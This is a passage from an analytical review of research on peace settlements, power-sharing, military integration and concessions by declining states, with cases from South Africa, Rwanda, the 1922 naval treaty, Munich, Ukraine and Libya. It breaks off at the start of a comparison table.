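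Guarantees have a perfect record partly because of how Walter defines them. American troops left Vietnam after the 1973 peace agreement, and an African force promised to Chad in 1979 did not arrive on schedule. She counts both wars as having no guarantee. This is reasonable, because a departing or absent army cannot protect anyone, but it makes the rule less useful to a negotiator who must judge a promise in advance. She also counts the 1976 settlement in Lebanon as a success, although historians usually date that civil war from 1975 to 1990. Even if we count Lebanon as a failure, five of the six guaranteed settlements succeeded, compared with two of the 11 others.

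Outsiders might also offer guarantees mainly where peace is already likely. To check this, Walter looked separately at the 17 wars with talks. Across all 41 wars, long and deadly ones were more likely to reach a settlement. Among the 17, only a guarantee and, to a lesser extent, a military stalemate predicted success. She also found that the parties usually agreed on political questions first and then insisted on security. In Uganda in 1985 they had agreed to form a new army and share its leadership, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the agreement. Cases like this show that the fighters wanted protection. They are weaker evidence that protection would have worked, since Britain and Canada may have declined because they expected the agreement to fail.

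In *Committing to Peace* (2002), Walter extended the period to 1992 and found that 62% of negotiations produced a signed agreement. The parties failed to implement almost half of these agreements, so finding acceptable terms was often easier than carrying them out.

Power sharing can partly replace outside troops. Sudan's 1972 settlement had the weakest guarantee in the 1997 study, little more than a personal promise from the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie. But it gave the south its own regional government and half the posts in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 agreement did little more than divide a cabinet between the two sides, and 14,000 American troops backed it. Zimbabwe's settlement had detailed terms and 1,200 Commonwealth troops. The rebel leader, Robert Mugabe, had earlier said he would rather the rebels controlled the army and the white leader, Ian Smith, held every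 seat in parliament than the other way round.

### Does more sharing make peace last longer?

Control of the army may matter most, but Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, found that peace was more likely to endure the more kinds of power a settlement shared or divided. They studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998, and recorded whether each settlement covered political power (such as seats in parliament), territorial power, military power and economic power (such as a share of oil money). They compared how long the settlements lasted using survival analysis, which can include settlements that have not yet failed. They suggest that several forms of sharing make former enemies feel safer because a party that loses one protection still has others.

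More provisions may not always be better. *The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements* (2009) argues that provisions shorten an agreement's life if they are burdensome for the government and hard to implement, because the government then has more reason to abandon them. A long list of concessions may reassure the rebels but also tempt the government to cheat, as in the models of weak institutions, where larger promises are harder to believe.

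Other evidence suggests that the type of provision matters. In *Why Peace Endures*, Caplan (2017) describes earlier research by Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild, which found that settlements lasted longest after long wars, in countries that had been democratic before, and where threatened groups received territorial autonomy and outside security guarantees. Martin has since disputed that pacts between elites are critical to peace. Caplan concludes that there is no consensus on what makes peace last.

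### How much does violence fall?

Some political violence continues after almost 90% of power-sharing agreements. *Building Bridges to Peace* (Mueller and Rauh, 2023) points out that this figure is weak evidence about whether the agreements help, because governments and rebels usually sign them in the middle of a war. A fairer test would compare each country with one that faced the same risk of violence but had no agreement.

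Mueller and Rauh studied more than 440 power-sharing agreements signed between 1989 and 2020. They used a computer model to forecast how much violence each country would suffer over the next 12 months, based on its record of violence. They then compared countries that signed an agreement with countries that had similar forecasts but did not sign one. The table shows the average change after an agreement, relative to the countries that did not sign. The percentages for deaths are approximate.

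| Period after the agreement | All agreements: months with any killing | All agreements: number of deaths | Comprehensive agreements: months with any killing | Comprehensive agreements: number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −2 points | −13% | −7 points | −33% |
| 12 months | −9 points | −29% | −14 points | −52% |
| 18 months | −12 points | −35% | −14 points | −59% |

The results for all agreements are uncertain, and over six months they could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for comprehensive agreements, which try to settle the whole conflict. By the twelfth month after a comprehensive agreement, the share of months with any killing was down by almost 20 percentage points and deaths by about 60%. Economic Policy's *Power-sharing agreements*, a summary for general readers, gives these two figures for agreements in general, which makes ordinary agreements look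 more effective than they were.

The effect seems to grow over time, but the longer periods include fewer agreements, because Mueller and Rauh left out any agreement that was soon followed by another. The six-month comparison includes 135 agreements of any kind, and the 18-month comparison includes only 47. Agreements that fail quickly are more likely to be replaced, so leaving them out could exaggerate the improvement. When Mueller and Rauh put the replaced agreements back in, violence still fell and the effect still grew over time.

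An earlier version of *Building Bridges to Peace* found smaller effects, with violence 8% less frequent and 18% less intense after agreements in general, and 10% less frequent and 30% less intense after comprehensive ones. The direction of the result therefore seems more reliable than its exact size.

It is also hard to say how much of the fall comes from sharing power. Every comprehensive agreement in the data also deals with the security forces, close to 90% deal with human rights, and close to 70% deal with justice system reform. Foreign aid and mediation often arrive at the same time. Mueller and Rauh therefore describe their result as the combined effect of an agreement and the policies that support it.

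One of those policies is peacekeeping, which increases sharply after comprehensive agreements. Accounting for it barely changes the results, and Mueller and Rauh find only weak evidence that peacekeepers reduce violence by themselves. They measured troops and budgets, while Walter studied whether outsiders had promised to protect the parties, so their finding doesn't necessarily contradict hers. Many peacekeepers have no orders to fight, and Walter expected such forces to achieve little.

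The forecasts leave open the possibility that fighters had already decided to stop before they signed an agreement. Two countries can have the same record of violence even though the fighters in one have privately made that decision. Violence would then fall after they signed, but the agreement might only have recorded their decision. Mueller and Rauh found that even a forecast based on millions of news articles was too pessimistic just before agreements. They take this as a sign that the agreements came as a surprise, but the forecast would also have been too pessimistic if the fighters had privately decided to stop.

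Power sharing has had varied results, as in Mozambique and Angola. Mozambique's 1992 agreement ended a 15-year war, and violence fell dramatically. Angola went through seven power-sharing agreements. The 1991 agreement brought peace only until late 1992, and the 1994 agreement brought a somewhat longer pause in the fighting.

### Ministries for rebels, seats for everyone

A peace agreement can hold between the sides that signed it while one of them keeps fighting other groups. In 2005 Sudan's government made a power-sharing deal with the main southern rebels, and in the same year it escalated its campaign against other rebels in Darfur. Ottmann (2020), in *Peace for our time?*, studied such fighting between signatories and armed groups outside the agreement. He followed 65 settlements, signed in 29 African and Asian countries between 1989 and 2006, for up to five years each.

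Ottmann separates personal posts, measured by the number of ministries the rebels hold, from structural arrangements. The structural arrangements are regional autonomy, guaranteed seats in parliament, and proportional representation, in which a party's share of seats roughly matches its share of votes. These arrangements open politics to many groups, whereas a ministry benefits the particular rebels who receive it.

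In his fullest model, each extra ministry held by rebels was associated with about 15% fewer deaths in a month, and each extra structural arrangement was associated with more than twice as many deaths. Rebels held six ministries on average after the agreements that gave them any. If each ministry had the same proportional effect, six would mean about 60% fewer deaths.

Ottmann argues that a rebel leader with a ministry can use its money to pay fighters and reward supporters, which makes it easier to deter or defeat new rebellions. Structural arrangements, he says, spread resources among people outside the deal, who can use them to organize. If he is right, some of the reduction comes from the two former enemies jointly suppressing everyone else. He counts only battle deaths, not massacres of civilians, so a government that terrorized a region into submission could look like a success.

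The sample also changes as settlements fail. Ottmann stops following a settlement when its signatories go back to war with each other, which happened to 32 of the 65, so the figures describe only settlements that had not yet failed. If a ministry helped a rebel leader return to war with the government, or stage a coup, as Roessler's work suggests it might, that would not count against power sharing in these figures.

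Other studies find better or neutral results for structural arrangements. Cammett and Malesky (2012), in *Power-Sharing in Post-Conflict Societies*, link more durable peace to closed-list proportional representation, in which voters choose a party and the party decides which of its candidates get the seats. They think this system leads to better government and public services, which give people less reason to rebel. Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*, find that proportional representation and regional autonomy do not prevent war from recurring.

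### Making one army out of two

Nearly 40% of civil war settlements between 1945 and 2006 called for some merging of the opposing forces. Negotiators hope that a mixed army will protect both sides, employ former fighters and show civilians that the old enemies can work together. Statistical studies generally find that settlements with military integration are less likely to break down. But most of these studies count promises to merge armies rather than actual mergers, and peace may have been easier to keep anyway in the countries where the two sides agreed to merge their armies.

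In Sustainable Security's *The Missing Link(s) Between Military Integration and Civil War Resumption*, the political scientist Roy Licklider describes a study he organized of 11 cases of military integration. He expected that merging armies would be difficult but that success would help prevent another war. He concluded the opposite on both points. No new army collapsed from fighting between former enemies in its ranks. But when each case's researchers looked for five ways integration might have preserved peace, they found little sign of any, except that a mixed army sometimes made integration elsewhere in society seem more legitimate.

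In Zimbabwe and Sudan, politicians started new violence that even a successfully merged army could not prevent. Licklider and Ronald Krebs conclude that outsiders should help if the parties want to merge their armies, but should not promote a merger. Integration is expensive, and a strong army may come to dominate a weak government. The study relies on what 11 teams observed, a loose test that could miss a modest effect, so it does not prove that integration is useless.

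How a government runs the new army may matter more than whether it admits former rebels. Berg (2020), in *Civil–Military Relations and Civil War Recurrence*, compared countries recovering from civil wars between 1960 and 2012. He also considers the evidence on integration inconclusive, but found that war was less likely to return where officers came from a range of groups and civilians had real oversight of the military. A rebel group may gain little if its soldiers join an army where one faction controls promotions and money.

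Many peace agreements contain little about how the fighters will disarm. Palik (2025), in *Costly Concessions*, examined 292 agreements concluded between 1975 and 2021. Only 78 had provisions for all three usual steps: collecting weapons, disbanding units and helping fighters return to civilian life. Of these 78, 62% gave outsiders a role, 55% set up a national commission to manage the work, and only 11% mentioned women associated with armed groups. Palik did not test whether the provisions kept the peace. If Walter is right, the 38% with no role for outsiders should be the hardest to carry out, which a later study could check.

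### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because parties tend to sign agreements where war is already likely. In Mueller and Rauh's data, countries with a middling forecast of violence had almost no chance of a power-sharing agreement in the next three months, compared with about 6% for those with the worst forecasts. Suppose that war resumes in 60% of dangerous cases without an agreement, 45% of those with one, and 20% of safer cases, where nobody needs an agreement. A researcher who compared the 45% with the 20% would conclude that agreements cause war, although they cut the risk in dangerous cases by a quarter.

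Studies can also overestimate how much power sharing helps. If exhausted armies are more willing to share power, the ones that sign deals might have stopped fighting anyway. Pospieszna and Schneider find that the way a war ended influences whether a country adopts power sharing, so a study that ignores this may attribute peace to the new institutions when it resulted from how the war ended.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count power sharing that exists only on paper. Sambanis (2020), in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, criticizes a widely used dataset for listing Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 as a leading example of shared government. The 1960 constitution reserves posts for Turkish Cypriots, but they no longer take part in the government, and the island has been divided since the Turkish invasion of 1974. Bormann and colleagues note that formal institutions are supposed to work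 by giving leaders reasons to share power in practice. Researchers who study only the formal rules can't learn what happens when leaders ignore them.

Counting only the power sharing that parties carry out creates a different problem. Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, studied 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power, and found that complete implementation significantly improved the prospects for peace. But a party that plans to return to war will probably stop keeping its promises first, so complete implementation may be a sign that peace was already going well.

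Studies disagree even on the number of cases. Sambanis reports that one study found nine cases of power sharing after civil wars since 1945, Hartzell and Hoddie found more than 30, and Cammett and Malesky found 53. The studies cover somewhat different periods and define power sharing differently. The count of nine is based on how far the rebels had achieved their aims, while other counts are based on whether particular institutions were present.

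Studies also define a return to war differently. Of the 32 settlements in Ottmann's sample that broke down, almost three quarters did so within a year. Berg leaves out pauses in fighting shorter than a year, and in his data about two thirds of renewed wars began at least three years after the previous one ended. Walter's account of the danger of disarming fits early failures best. By the third year most soldiers have usually disarmed or refused to, and arguments over budgets, promotions and elections may matter more.

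The evidence is most consistent for limits on government power that protect ordinary people. Mueller and Rauh cite work by Scott Gates and colleagues, who found that constraints on what a government can do to weaker groups reduce violence more reliably than joint cabinets or regional autonomy. In Mueller and Rauh's own data, strong and equal access to justice is among the factors most closely associated with lower violence. This is a correlation over decades, and it may partly reflect that peace makes it easier to run fair courts.

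### South Africa, 1990–1994

South Africa's white rulers gave up power without having lost a war. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalized the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against white rule, and released its leader, Nelson Mandela. Whites made up about an eighth of the population, so a free election was almost certain to put the ANC in office. The government's power was declining, but its army was still far stronger than the ANC's guerrilla force. It could have kept fighting while it had that advantage.

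Instead, the two sides negotiated an interim constitution in 1993. For up to five years, any party with at least 5% of the seats in the National Assembly could claim a proportional share of the cabinet, and any party with at least 20% could name a deputy president. The ANC won almost 63% of the vote in April 1994. De Klerk's National Party won 20%, and he became a deputy president under Mandela. White civil servants kept their jobs and pensions for the time being, and Georg Meiring, who had led the old army, became head of the new one, which absorbed the guerrillas.

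South Africa avoided a civil war, but about 14,000 people died in political violence during the transition, many of them in fighting between supporters of the ANC and Inkatha. Inkatha, a mainly Zulu party, agreed to take part in the election only a week before voting began. Constand Viljoen, a retired chief of the armed forces, had been organizing Afrikaners for armed resistance, but he too decided to contest the election.

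No foreign army guaranteed the settlement, which seems to count against Walter's argument. But the side losing political power did not have to disarm first, and its own officers commanded the merged army. The ANC took a greater military risk, since those officers could have turned on it, but it would soon control the government and its budget. The arrangement avoided the situation Walter worries about most, in which a party has given up its weapons and has nothing else to protect it.

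South Africa's shared cabinet may have mattered less than the other protections whites had. The National Party left the government in 1996, well before the planned five years were up, and war did not follow. By then whites could rely on an independent constitutional court, which could reject the final constitution and sent the first draft back. They also still owned most of the economy, so a government that drove them out would have badly damaged it. Sanctions had made continued white rule more expensive, and the end of the Cold War had made ANC rule less frightening. We therefore can't say how much of the peace came from sharing power.

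### Rwanda and the Arusha Accords

Rwanda's government also agreed to share power, and genocide followed. In 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel movement made up mostly of Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda. The government, led by President Juvénal Habyarimana, drew its support from the Hutu majority. The two sides signed the Arusha Accords in August 1993. Under the accords, the president's party and the RPF would each get five of the 21 ministries, and opposition parties would share the rest. The RPF would provide 40% of the soldiers and half of the officers in a new, smaller army.

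The new government never took office. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the president's plane, and Hutu extremists took control. Over about 100 days, soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. The RPF resumed the war and won in July.

Critics of the Accords say they helped cause the genocide by threatening the people best able to block the agreement. The political scientist Alan Kuperman has argued that foreign mediators pressed the government into terms its hard-liners saw as a mortal danger, without providing a force that could protect the hard-liners' likely victims. The models make this argument plausible. Under the Accords, the president's circle would have lost most of the ministries and much of the army, and thousands of government soldiers would have lost their jobs. Anyone who expected to be helpless afterwards had a reason to strike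 first. In October 1993, Tutsi officers in neighboring Burundi murdered that country's first elected Hutu president, which made a shared army look even more dangerous.

The RPF refused to let the most extreme Hutu party into the new government. Some think this exclusion turned the party against the deal, while others doubt that a movement committed to ethnic hatred would have behaved better inside the cabinet.

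Defenders of the Accords point out that much of the danger predated the agreement. Local officials had organized massacres of Tutsi since 1990, and the militias that later led the killing had begun training in 1992. The RPF's offensive of February 1993 had also brought it close to the capital, so the president's circle would probably have feared losing power even without a deal. Scott Straus, who interviewed convicted killers, puts more weight on the renewed war and the president's death than on the terms signed at Arusha.

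Rwanda, which Walter counts as a case of failed negotiations, fits her theory because the outside guarantee was too weak to give the extremists much reason to fear that outsiders would enforce the deal. The United Nations sent about 2,500 peacekeepers, far more than the 500 soldiers she required for a moderate guarantee in her 1997 study, so troop numbers alone would make Rwanda a counterexample. But in January 1994 UN headquarters refused to let the force's commander raid hidden weapons stores, and after the murder of ten Belgian peacekeepers in April, the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270.

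The Accords probably gave the extremists another reason to act and a deadline. Fear of losing power could explain an attack on the RPF or on Hutu politicians who supported the deal, but it doesn't by itself explain a decision to kill Tutsi farmers and children who had no part in either army. Those killings also required leaders who treated every Tutsi as an enemy and militias ready to act on that view.

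## What happened when states gave up power to rivals?

Concessions between states should be less dangerous than disarming after a civil war, because a state that gives up some power usually keeps an army. But the results have varied widely. The United States and Britain stayed at peace after they limited their navies in 1922, but Czechoslovakia lost its independence less than six months after it gave up its border defenses in 1938.

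### Scrapping battleships in 1922

After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy and the United States was about to overtake it. American output had passed that of the whole British Empire in 1916, and President Woodrow Wilson was building what he wanted to be "incomparably the greatest navy in the world". In The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, the naval historian John Maurer writes that Prime Minister David Lloyd George feared a shipbuilding race would lead to war, as the race with Germany had. In December 1920 Lloyd George told his colleagues that a decision to compete might be even bigger than the decision to fight in 1914.

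In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap or stop building. The delegates signed the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy, and Japan* (1922) three months later. It limited capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The United States, the rising party, gave up the most future power. By Chadefaux's count, it destroyed 11 unfinished ships and 15 existing ones.

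A country could not easily reverse this concession. It had to make each ship it gave up unfit for combat within six months, and sink it, break it up or turn it into a target within 18 months. The treaty required countries to tell each other about new ships but had no inspections. However, battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. No outsider guaranteed the deal, and any party could leave at the end of 1936 if it gave two years' notice.

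Japan's naval planners wanted 70% of American naval strength, and the United States offered 60%. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% in return for a freeze on American and British bases in the western Pacific. This was a good trade for Japan. If the United States kept half of its fleet in the Atlantic, Japan's 315,000 tons would face only 262,500 American tons in the Pacific, and the American ships would have no large base near Japan.

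The Washington treaty probably did not prevent a war between Britain and the United States. Chadefaux quotes officials who thought such a war possible, but one of them, the British diplomat Robert Vansittart, was writing in 1927, five years after the treaty. Christopher Hall's 1982 Oxford thesis describes 1927 as the low point of relations between the two countries, after naval talks in Geneva failed. The treaty had limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built more.

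Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* that the treaty mostly confirmed what governments had already decided. In 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to assume there would be no great war for ten years. The US Congress wanted to spend less. Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915, to almost a third of all government spending, and Katō knew Japan could not afford the fleet he had planned.

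If Congress would have cancelled some of the American ships anyway, the United States gave up less than it seemed to. But each government could save money on ships more safely if the others did too. President Warren Harding had privately said that the United States would enter a naval arms race if the others refused to settle. Senior Japanese naval officers advised Katō that Japan could not match the number of ships the United States would build if the conference failed.

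The arrangement with Japan did not last. Many Japanese officers considered the ratio an insult, and after the agreement Japan began to treat war with the United States as inevitable in its defense policy. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and its delegates walked out of new talks in London on 15 January 1936, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. In December 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Two of the aircraft carriers it used, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, were capital ships it had converted under an exception in the treaty.

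Costlow thinks the treaty helped cause this. Congress and Parliament expected further limits, so they were reluctant to pay even for ships the treaty allowed, and both countries were slow to rearm in the 1930s. In September 1941 a Japanese government document predicted that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the autumn of 1942, and that Japan would then have to surrender without a fight. Japan was reasoning as a declining power, which supports Copeland's account of the attack. But the treaty had expired almost five years earlier, so Britain and the United States could have closed the gap sooner.

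### Sharing coal and steel

The Washington treaty limited weapons but left each country free to build up the industries that made them. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority. He wanted to make war between the two countries "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community.

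West Germany was the rising power because its economy was recovering quickly from the war. It gave up sole control of its coal and steel industries, which it would have needed to rearm, and France accepted the same rules. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community could monitor production and fine companies that broke the rules, but it had no force to make a government obey. Chadefaux argues that monitoring was still valuable because it would give early warning of a breach, and the rules were precise enough that a government could not pass off a lasting breach as an accident. The Community also let West Germany keep growing, whereas the peace terms of 1919 had made growth difficult for Germany.

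West Germany gave up less than it seems, because the occupying powers already limited its steel output and supervised the Ruhr, its main industrial region. The Community replaced these controls on Germany alone with rules for all six members, so West Germany gained freedom by joining. France also had an economic motive. The historian Alan Milward argued that it wanted secure access to German coal for its own steel industry.

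France and Germany have not fought since, but American protection may explain more of this than the Community does. Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018) points out that after 1945 Britain, France and Germany all relied on the United States, which was much stronger than any of them. West Germany had no army until 1955, and it placed the new one under NATO command. Coal and steel later lost much of their military importance, and the old rivalry did not return when the treaty expired in 2002. The Community may have helped mainly by making France willing to accept a strong German economy.

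### Britain gives way to the United States

Around 1900, the declining party made most of the concessions. Britain gave ground to the United States on several disputes in the Americas:

- In 1896 it agreed to arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, as President Grover Cleveland had demanded. The arbitrators gave Britain most of the land.
- In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to prevent the United States from having sole control of a canal across Central America.
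- In 1903 the British member of a tribunal on Alaska's border sided with the Americans against the two Canadian members.
- Between 1904 and 1906 it withdrew most of its warships from the region and its last garrisons from Canada.

Nobody guaranteed that the United States would show restraint, and it promised Britain little in return. Britain could have sent its ships back, but the growth of the American fleet soon made that pointless. Britain's leaders knew what they were giving up. In 1902 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, wrote privately that Britain could have reduced American power to a manageable level by intervening in the American Civil War, and that such a chance would not come again.

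Britain and the United States stayed at peace and later became allies. A dispute over Panama Canal tolls tested American restraint after the balance had shifted. In 1912 Congress exempted American coastal ships from the tolls, which Britain considered a breach of the 1901 treaty. President Wilson persuaded Congress to repeal the exemption in 1914, although Britain could not have forced the repeal.

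Britain also lost little by making these concessions. None of them left the British Isles more vulnerable, and the navy needed its ships closer to home as Germany's fleet grew. Kyle Haynes, whose work Graefrath describes, argues that declining states hesitate to withdraw from a region unless another state will maintain an order they can accept. The United States was such a state because, like Britain, it wanted to keep other European powers out of the Americas.

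Defense One calls this the only peaceful transfer of world leadership in history. If that is right, we have no second case to help us tell whether the concessions kept the peace, or whether trade, a common language or a shared fear of Germany would have kept it without them.

### Czechoslovakia loses its border defenses

In September 1938 Germany, the rising power, demanded the Sudetenland, the mostly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich without letting the Czechoslovak government take part. The region contained the mountains and fortifications that protected Czechoslovakia from Germany. German troops occupied it within ten days, and Czechoslovakia had no way to get it back.

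Germany promised to make no more territorial demands in Europe. Britain and France promised to guarantee Czechoslovakia's new borders, and Germany and Italy were to join them later, but the four never agreed on a formal guarantee. In March 1939 Slovakia declared independence under German pressure, and German troops occupied the Czech lands the next day. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told Parliament that the guarantee no longer applied because Czechoslovakia had broken up. Germany gained a large arms industry and used Czech-built tanks in its invasion of France in 1940.

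In Fearon's model of piecemeal concessions, a state may prefer war to giving up a position whose loss would cause a sudden, large shift in the balance of power. The Sudetenland was such a position. Czechoslovakia had mobilized about a million men to defend it, but Britain and France made clear that the country would fight alone if it refused their terms. Its chances without allies were poor even behind its fortifications, so Germany, Italy, Britain and France had forced it into a choice that no state would make freely.

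Defenders of the Munich Agreement say it gave Britain a year to build fighter aircraft and radar stations. Critics reply that Germany used the same year to rearm, and that some German generals had thought their country too weak to fight in 1938. Refusing Germany's demands might not have saved Czechoslovakia either. Poland rejected German demands in 1939 with a British guarantee, and it suffered far heavier losses than Czechoslovakia in the war that followed.

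### Ukraine's nuclear weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited 176 long-range missiles, more than 1,800 warheads for long-range weapons and about 2,600 shorter-range nuclear weapons, according to Euromaidan Press (2014). Only Russia and the United States had more. Ukraine had sent all the warheads to Russia by 1996. In return it got fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money to dismantle the missiles, and promises about its security.

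In the *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), signed in Budapest, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. But the memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. The three powers had to seek action from the UN Security Council only if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons, and Russia could veto any such action. In other cases they agreed only to consult. Ukraine's decision to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory was visible and practically irreversible, while Russia could break its promise whenever it wanted. Russia did so when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

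Ukraine may seem to have suffered because it gave up its nuclear weapons. Lawfare's *Ukraine's Nuclear Moment* reports that Bill Clinton, who signed the memorandum for the United States, has expressed regret for pressing Ukraine to agree. In a 1993 poll cited in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023), 45% of Ukrainian respondents wanted nuclear status for their country and 35% preferred disarmament.

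But Ukraine could not have fired the weapons, because electronic locks prevented anyone but Moscow from using them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Despite the Threat it Faces, Ukraine Was Right to Give Up its Nuclear Weapons*. Euromaidan Press cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could have broken the codes and taken full control within 12 to 18 months. Even if they were right, Russia might have noticed the attempt and would have had a strong reason to attack before it succeeded. Ukraine would have become a rising party that was visibly arming, and Debs and Monteiro expect a threat of attack to work in that situation.

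Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disarmed Ukraine faced a 50% chance of invasion over the next 30 years, and that working nuclear weapons would have cut this to 10%. Trying to keep the weapons would have made Ukraine safer only if the chance of a Russian attack during the attempt was below about 44%. People who disagree about Ukraine's 1994 decision to disarm partly disagree about how likely such an attack was, which nobody can observe.

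Mariana Budjeryn, who has written a history of Ukraine's nuclear disarmament, does not consider it a mistake. According to Lawfare, she objects to imagining that Ukraine could have kept the weapons while everything else stayed the same. Its economy was collapsing, and it needed Western recognition and Russian energy. According to Responsible Statecraft's (2023) account of her book, keeping the weapons would have isolated Ukraine, and building the industry to maintain them would have been too expensive. In an earlier article, *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?* (2016), she complained that the usual story leaves out important facts.

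Ukraine's leaders also saw the weapons as more than protection against Russia. In *Interpreting the Bomb*, Sinovets and Budjeryn question whether other states see nuclear weapons the way American strategists do, and discuss Ukraine's claims to own the weapons as well as their value as a deterrent. If Ukraine mainly wanted payment and recognition as an independent state, it got much of what it sought. But it got no credible promise of help if Russia recovered its strength and attacked.

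Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up Soviet nuclear weapons and received similar promises in Budapest on the same day. Russia did not invade either country in the following three decades. Both stayed in a military alliance with Russia, while many Ukrainians wanted to join the European Union and NATO. Giving up nuclear weapons may have left Ukraine exposed, but it does not explain why Russia chose to attack.

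### Libya's weapons program

Libya had much less to give up. In December 2003 its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed after secret talks with Britain and the United States to abandon his nuclear and chemical weapons programs and his longer-range missiles. A finished nuclear weapon would have made Libya a rising party, but Libya was years away from one, and much of the equipment it had bought was still in crates. American and British teams flew the most important parts out of the country, and international inspectors checked what remained.

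The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, so Libya received real benefits. Neither the United States nor Britain promised to protect Gaddafi's government. When a revolt broke out in 2011, the UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft bombed his army. Rebels killed him that October. By then George W. Bush and Tony Blair, who had made the deal, had left office.

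North Korea's government said Libya had been tricked into disarming, and used this to justify keeping its own nuclear weapons. The argument is strong if Libya would otherwise have had a bomb by 2011, because NATO would probably not have risked attacking a nuclear-armed state. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that poor management crippled the Libyan program for decades. An unfinished program can also attract an attack. Iran had never built a weapon when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

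NATO intervened because of the revolt, and no government had planned in 2003 to disarm Libya and then overthrow Gaddafi. That would not reassure another ruler considering a similar deal, because he has to judge what later governments might do in unforeseen circumstances, as well as whether the current negotiators are sincere.

### Do declining great powers suffer when they pull back?

In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent looked for a pattern in a larger set of cases. They studied retrenchment, a policy of cutting back foreign commitments and military costs in response to decline. They counted a great power as declining if it fell in the ranking of great powers by economic output and did not regain its place for at least five years, which gave them 18 cases since 1870.

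The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment* reports that the declining power retrenched in 11 to 15 of 18 cases in which a state fell in rank. Retrenchment could mean cutting the military, relying more on allies or avoiding disputes. The count is a range because some cases were hard to classify. States that declined faster cut back more. War broke out near the change in rank in only one to four of the 18 cases.

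| Behavior over five years | Declining great powers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Change in military personnel | −0.8% | +2.1% |
| Change in military spending | +2.2% | +8.4% |
| New alliance agreements | 3.6 (large declines) | 1.75 (average great power) |

Declining powers were also about a quarter less likely than the average great power to start a dispute or be involved in one. Six of the 15 states that retrenched later recovered their rank, while none of the three that didn't retrench recovered theirs. That difference could be due to chance, since if every declining state had a 40% chance of recovery whatever it did, there would still be a 22% chance that none of the three would recover.

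MacDonald and Parent found few wars, while Allison counted 12 in 16 cases, but they studied different kinds of cases. Allison chose cases in which a rising power challenged an established one. MacDonald and Parent included any lasting change in economic rank, such as a fall from third to fourth place, which may give a country little reason to fight. Defense One objects that losing first place is different, because the leading state sets many of the rules that others have to follow.

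The sample also draws heavily on two countries. MacDonald and Parent reduced it to 16 cases in their 2018 book, *Twilight of the Titans*. According to Defense One, Britain is the declining power in six of them and Germany is the rising power in eight. The results may therefore reflect how Britain and Germany behaved more than how great powers behave in general.

In *Decline or Renewal?*, Zelikow (2019) criticizes MacDonald and Parent's use of economic output to identify decline. Their data include no American decline, although many Americans in the 1970s believed their country was weakening. The data also omit China, which attacked India during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward but turned to the United States for support after the Cultural Revolution had weakened it. MacDonald and Parent reply that output is objective and works for every country and period. Zelikow still accepts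 their main argument and thinks a larger sample based on what leaders believed would support it.

The measure also leaves out Germany in 1914, which feared decline but had not lost its place to Russia. Zelikow adds that Russia had retrenched after its defeat by Japan in 1905. It settled its rivalry with Britain, strengthened its alliance with France and rebuilt its economy. Retrenchment turned Russia from a declining power into a rising one, and in 1912 it began the military program that so alarmed German leaders.

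Graefrath makes a different objection, that the word "retrenchment" covers policies with little in common. He separates four kinds of withdrawal:

- Cutting back removes some troops and leaves other ties in place. The United States reduced its forces in South Korea from more than 40,000 in the mid-1970s to under 36,000 in 1992, and offered extra aid to reassure the government there.
- Delegating removes all the troops but keeps control through local leaders. The Soviet Union did this in Romania in 1958.
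- Downsizing reduces military, economic and diplomatic involvement together but ends none of them.
- Abandoning ends all three.

Graefrath argues that rivals gain an opening when a great power loses its authority over a place, whether or not its soldiers have left, and that only abandonment regularly has this effect. His evidence is three cases that he calls plausibility probes, so the argument is still a hypothesis. If he is right, a study that averages abandonment with the other three kinds will make it look safer than it is.

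### What separates the good outcomes from the bad?

The six cases differ in what the party received, who protected it and how well it could still defend itself.

| Party that gave up power | What it received | Outside protection | Could it still defend itself? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1922 | Equal limits on Britain, stricter ones on Japan | None | Yes | Peace with Britain, war with Japan in 1941 |
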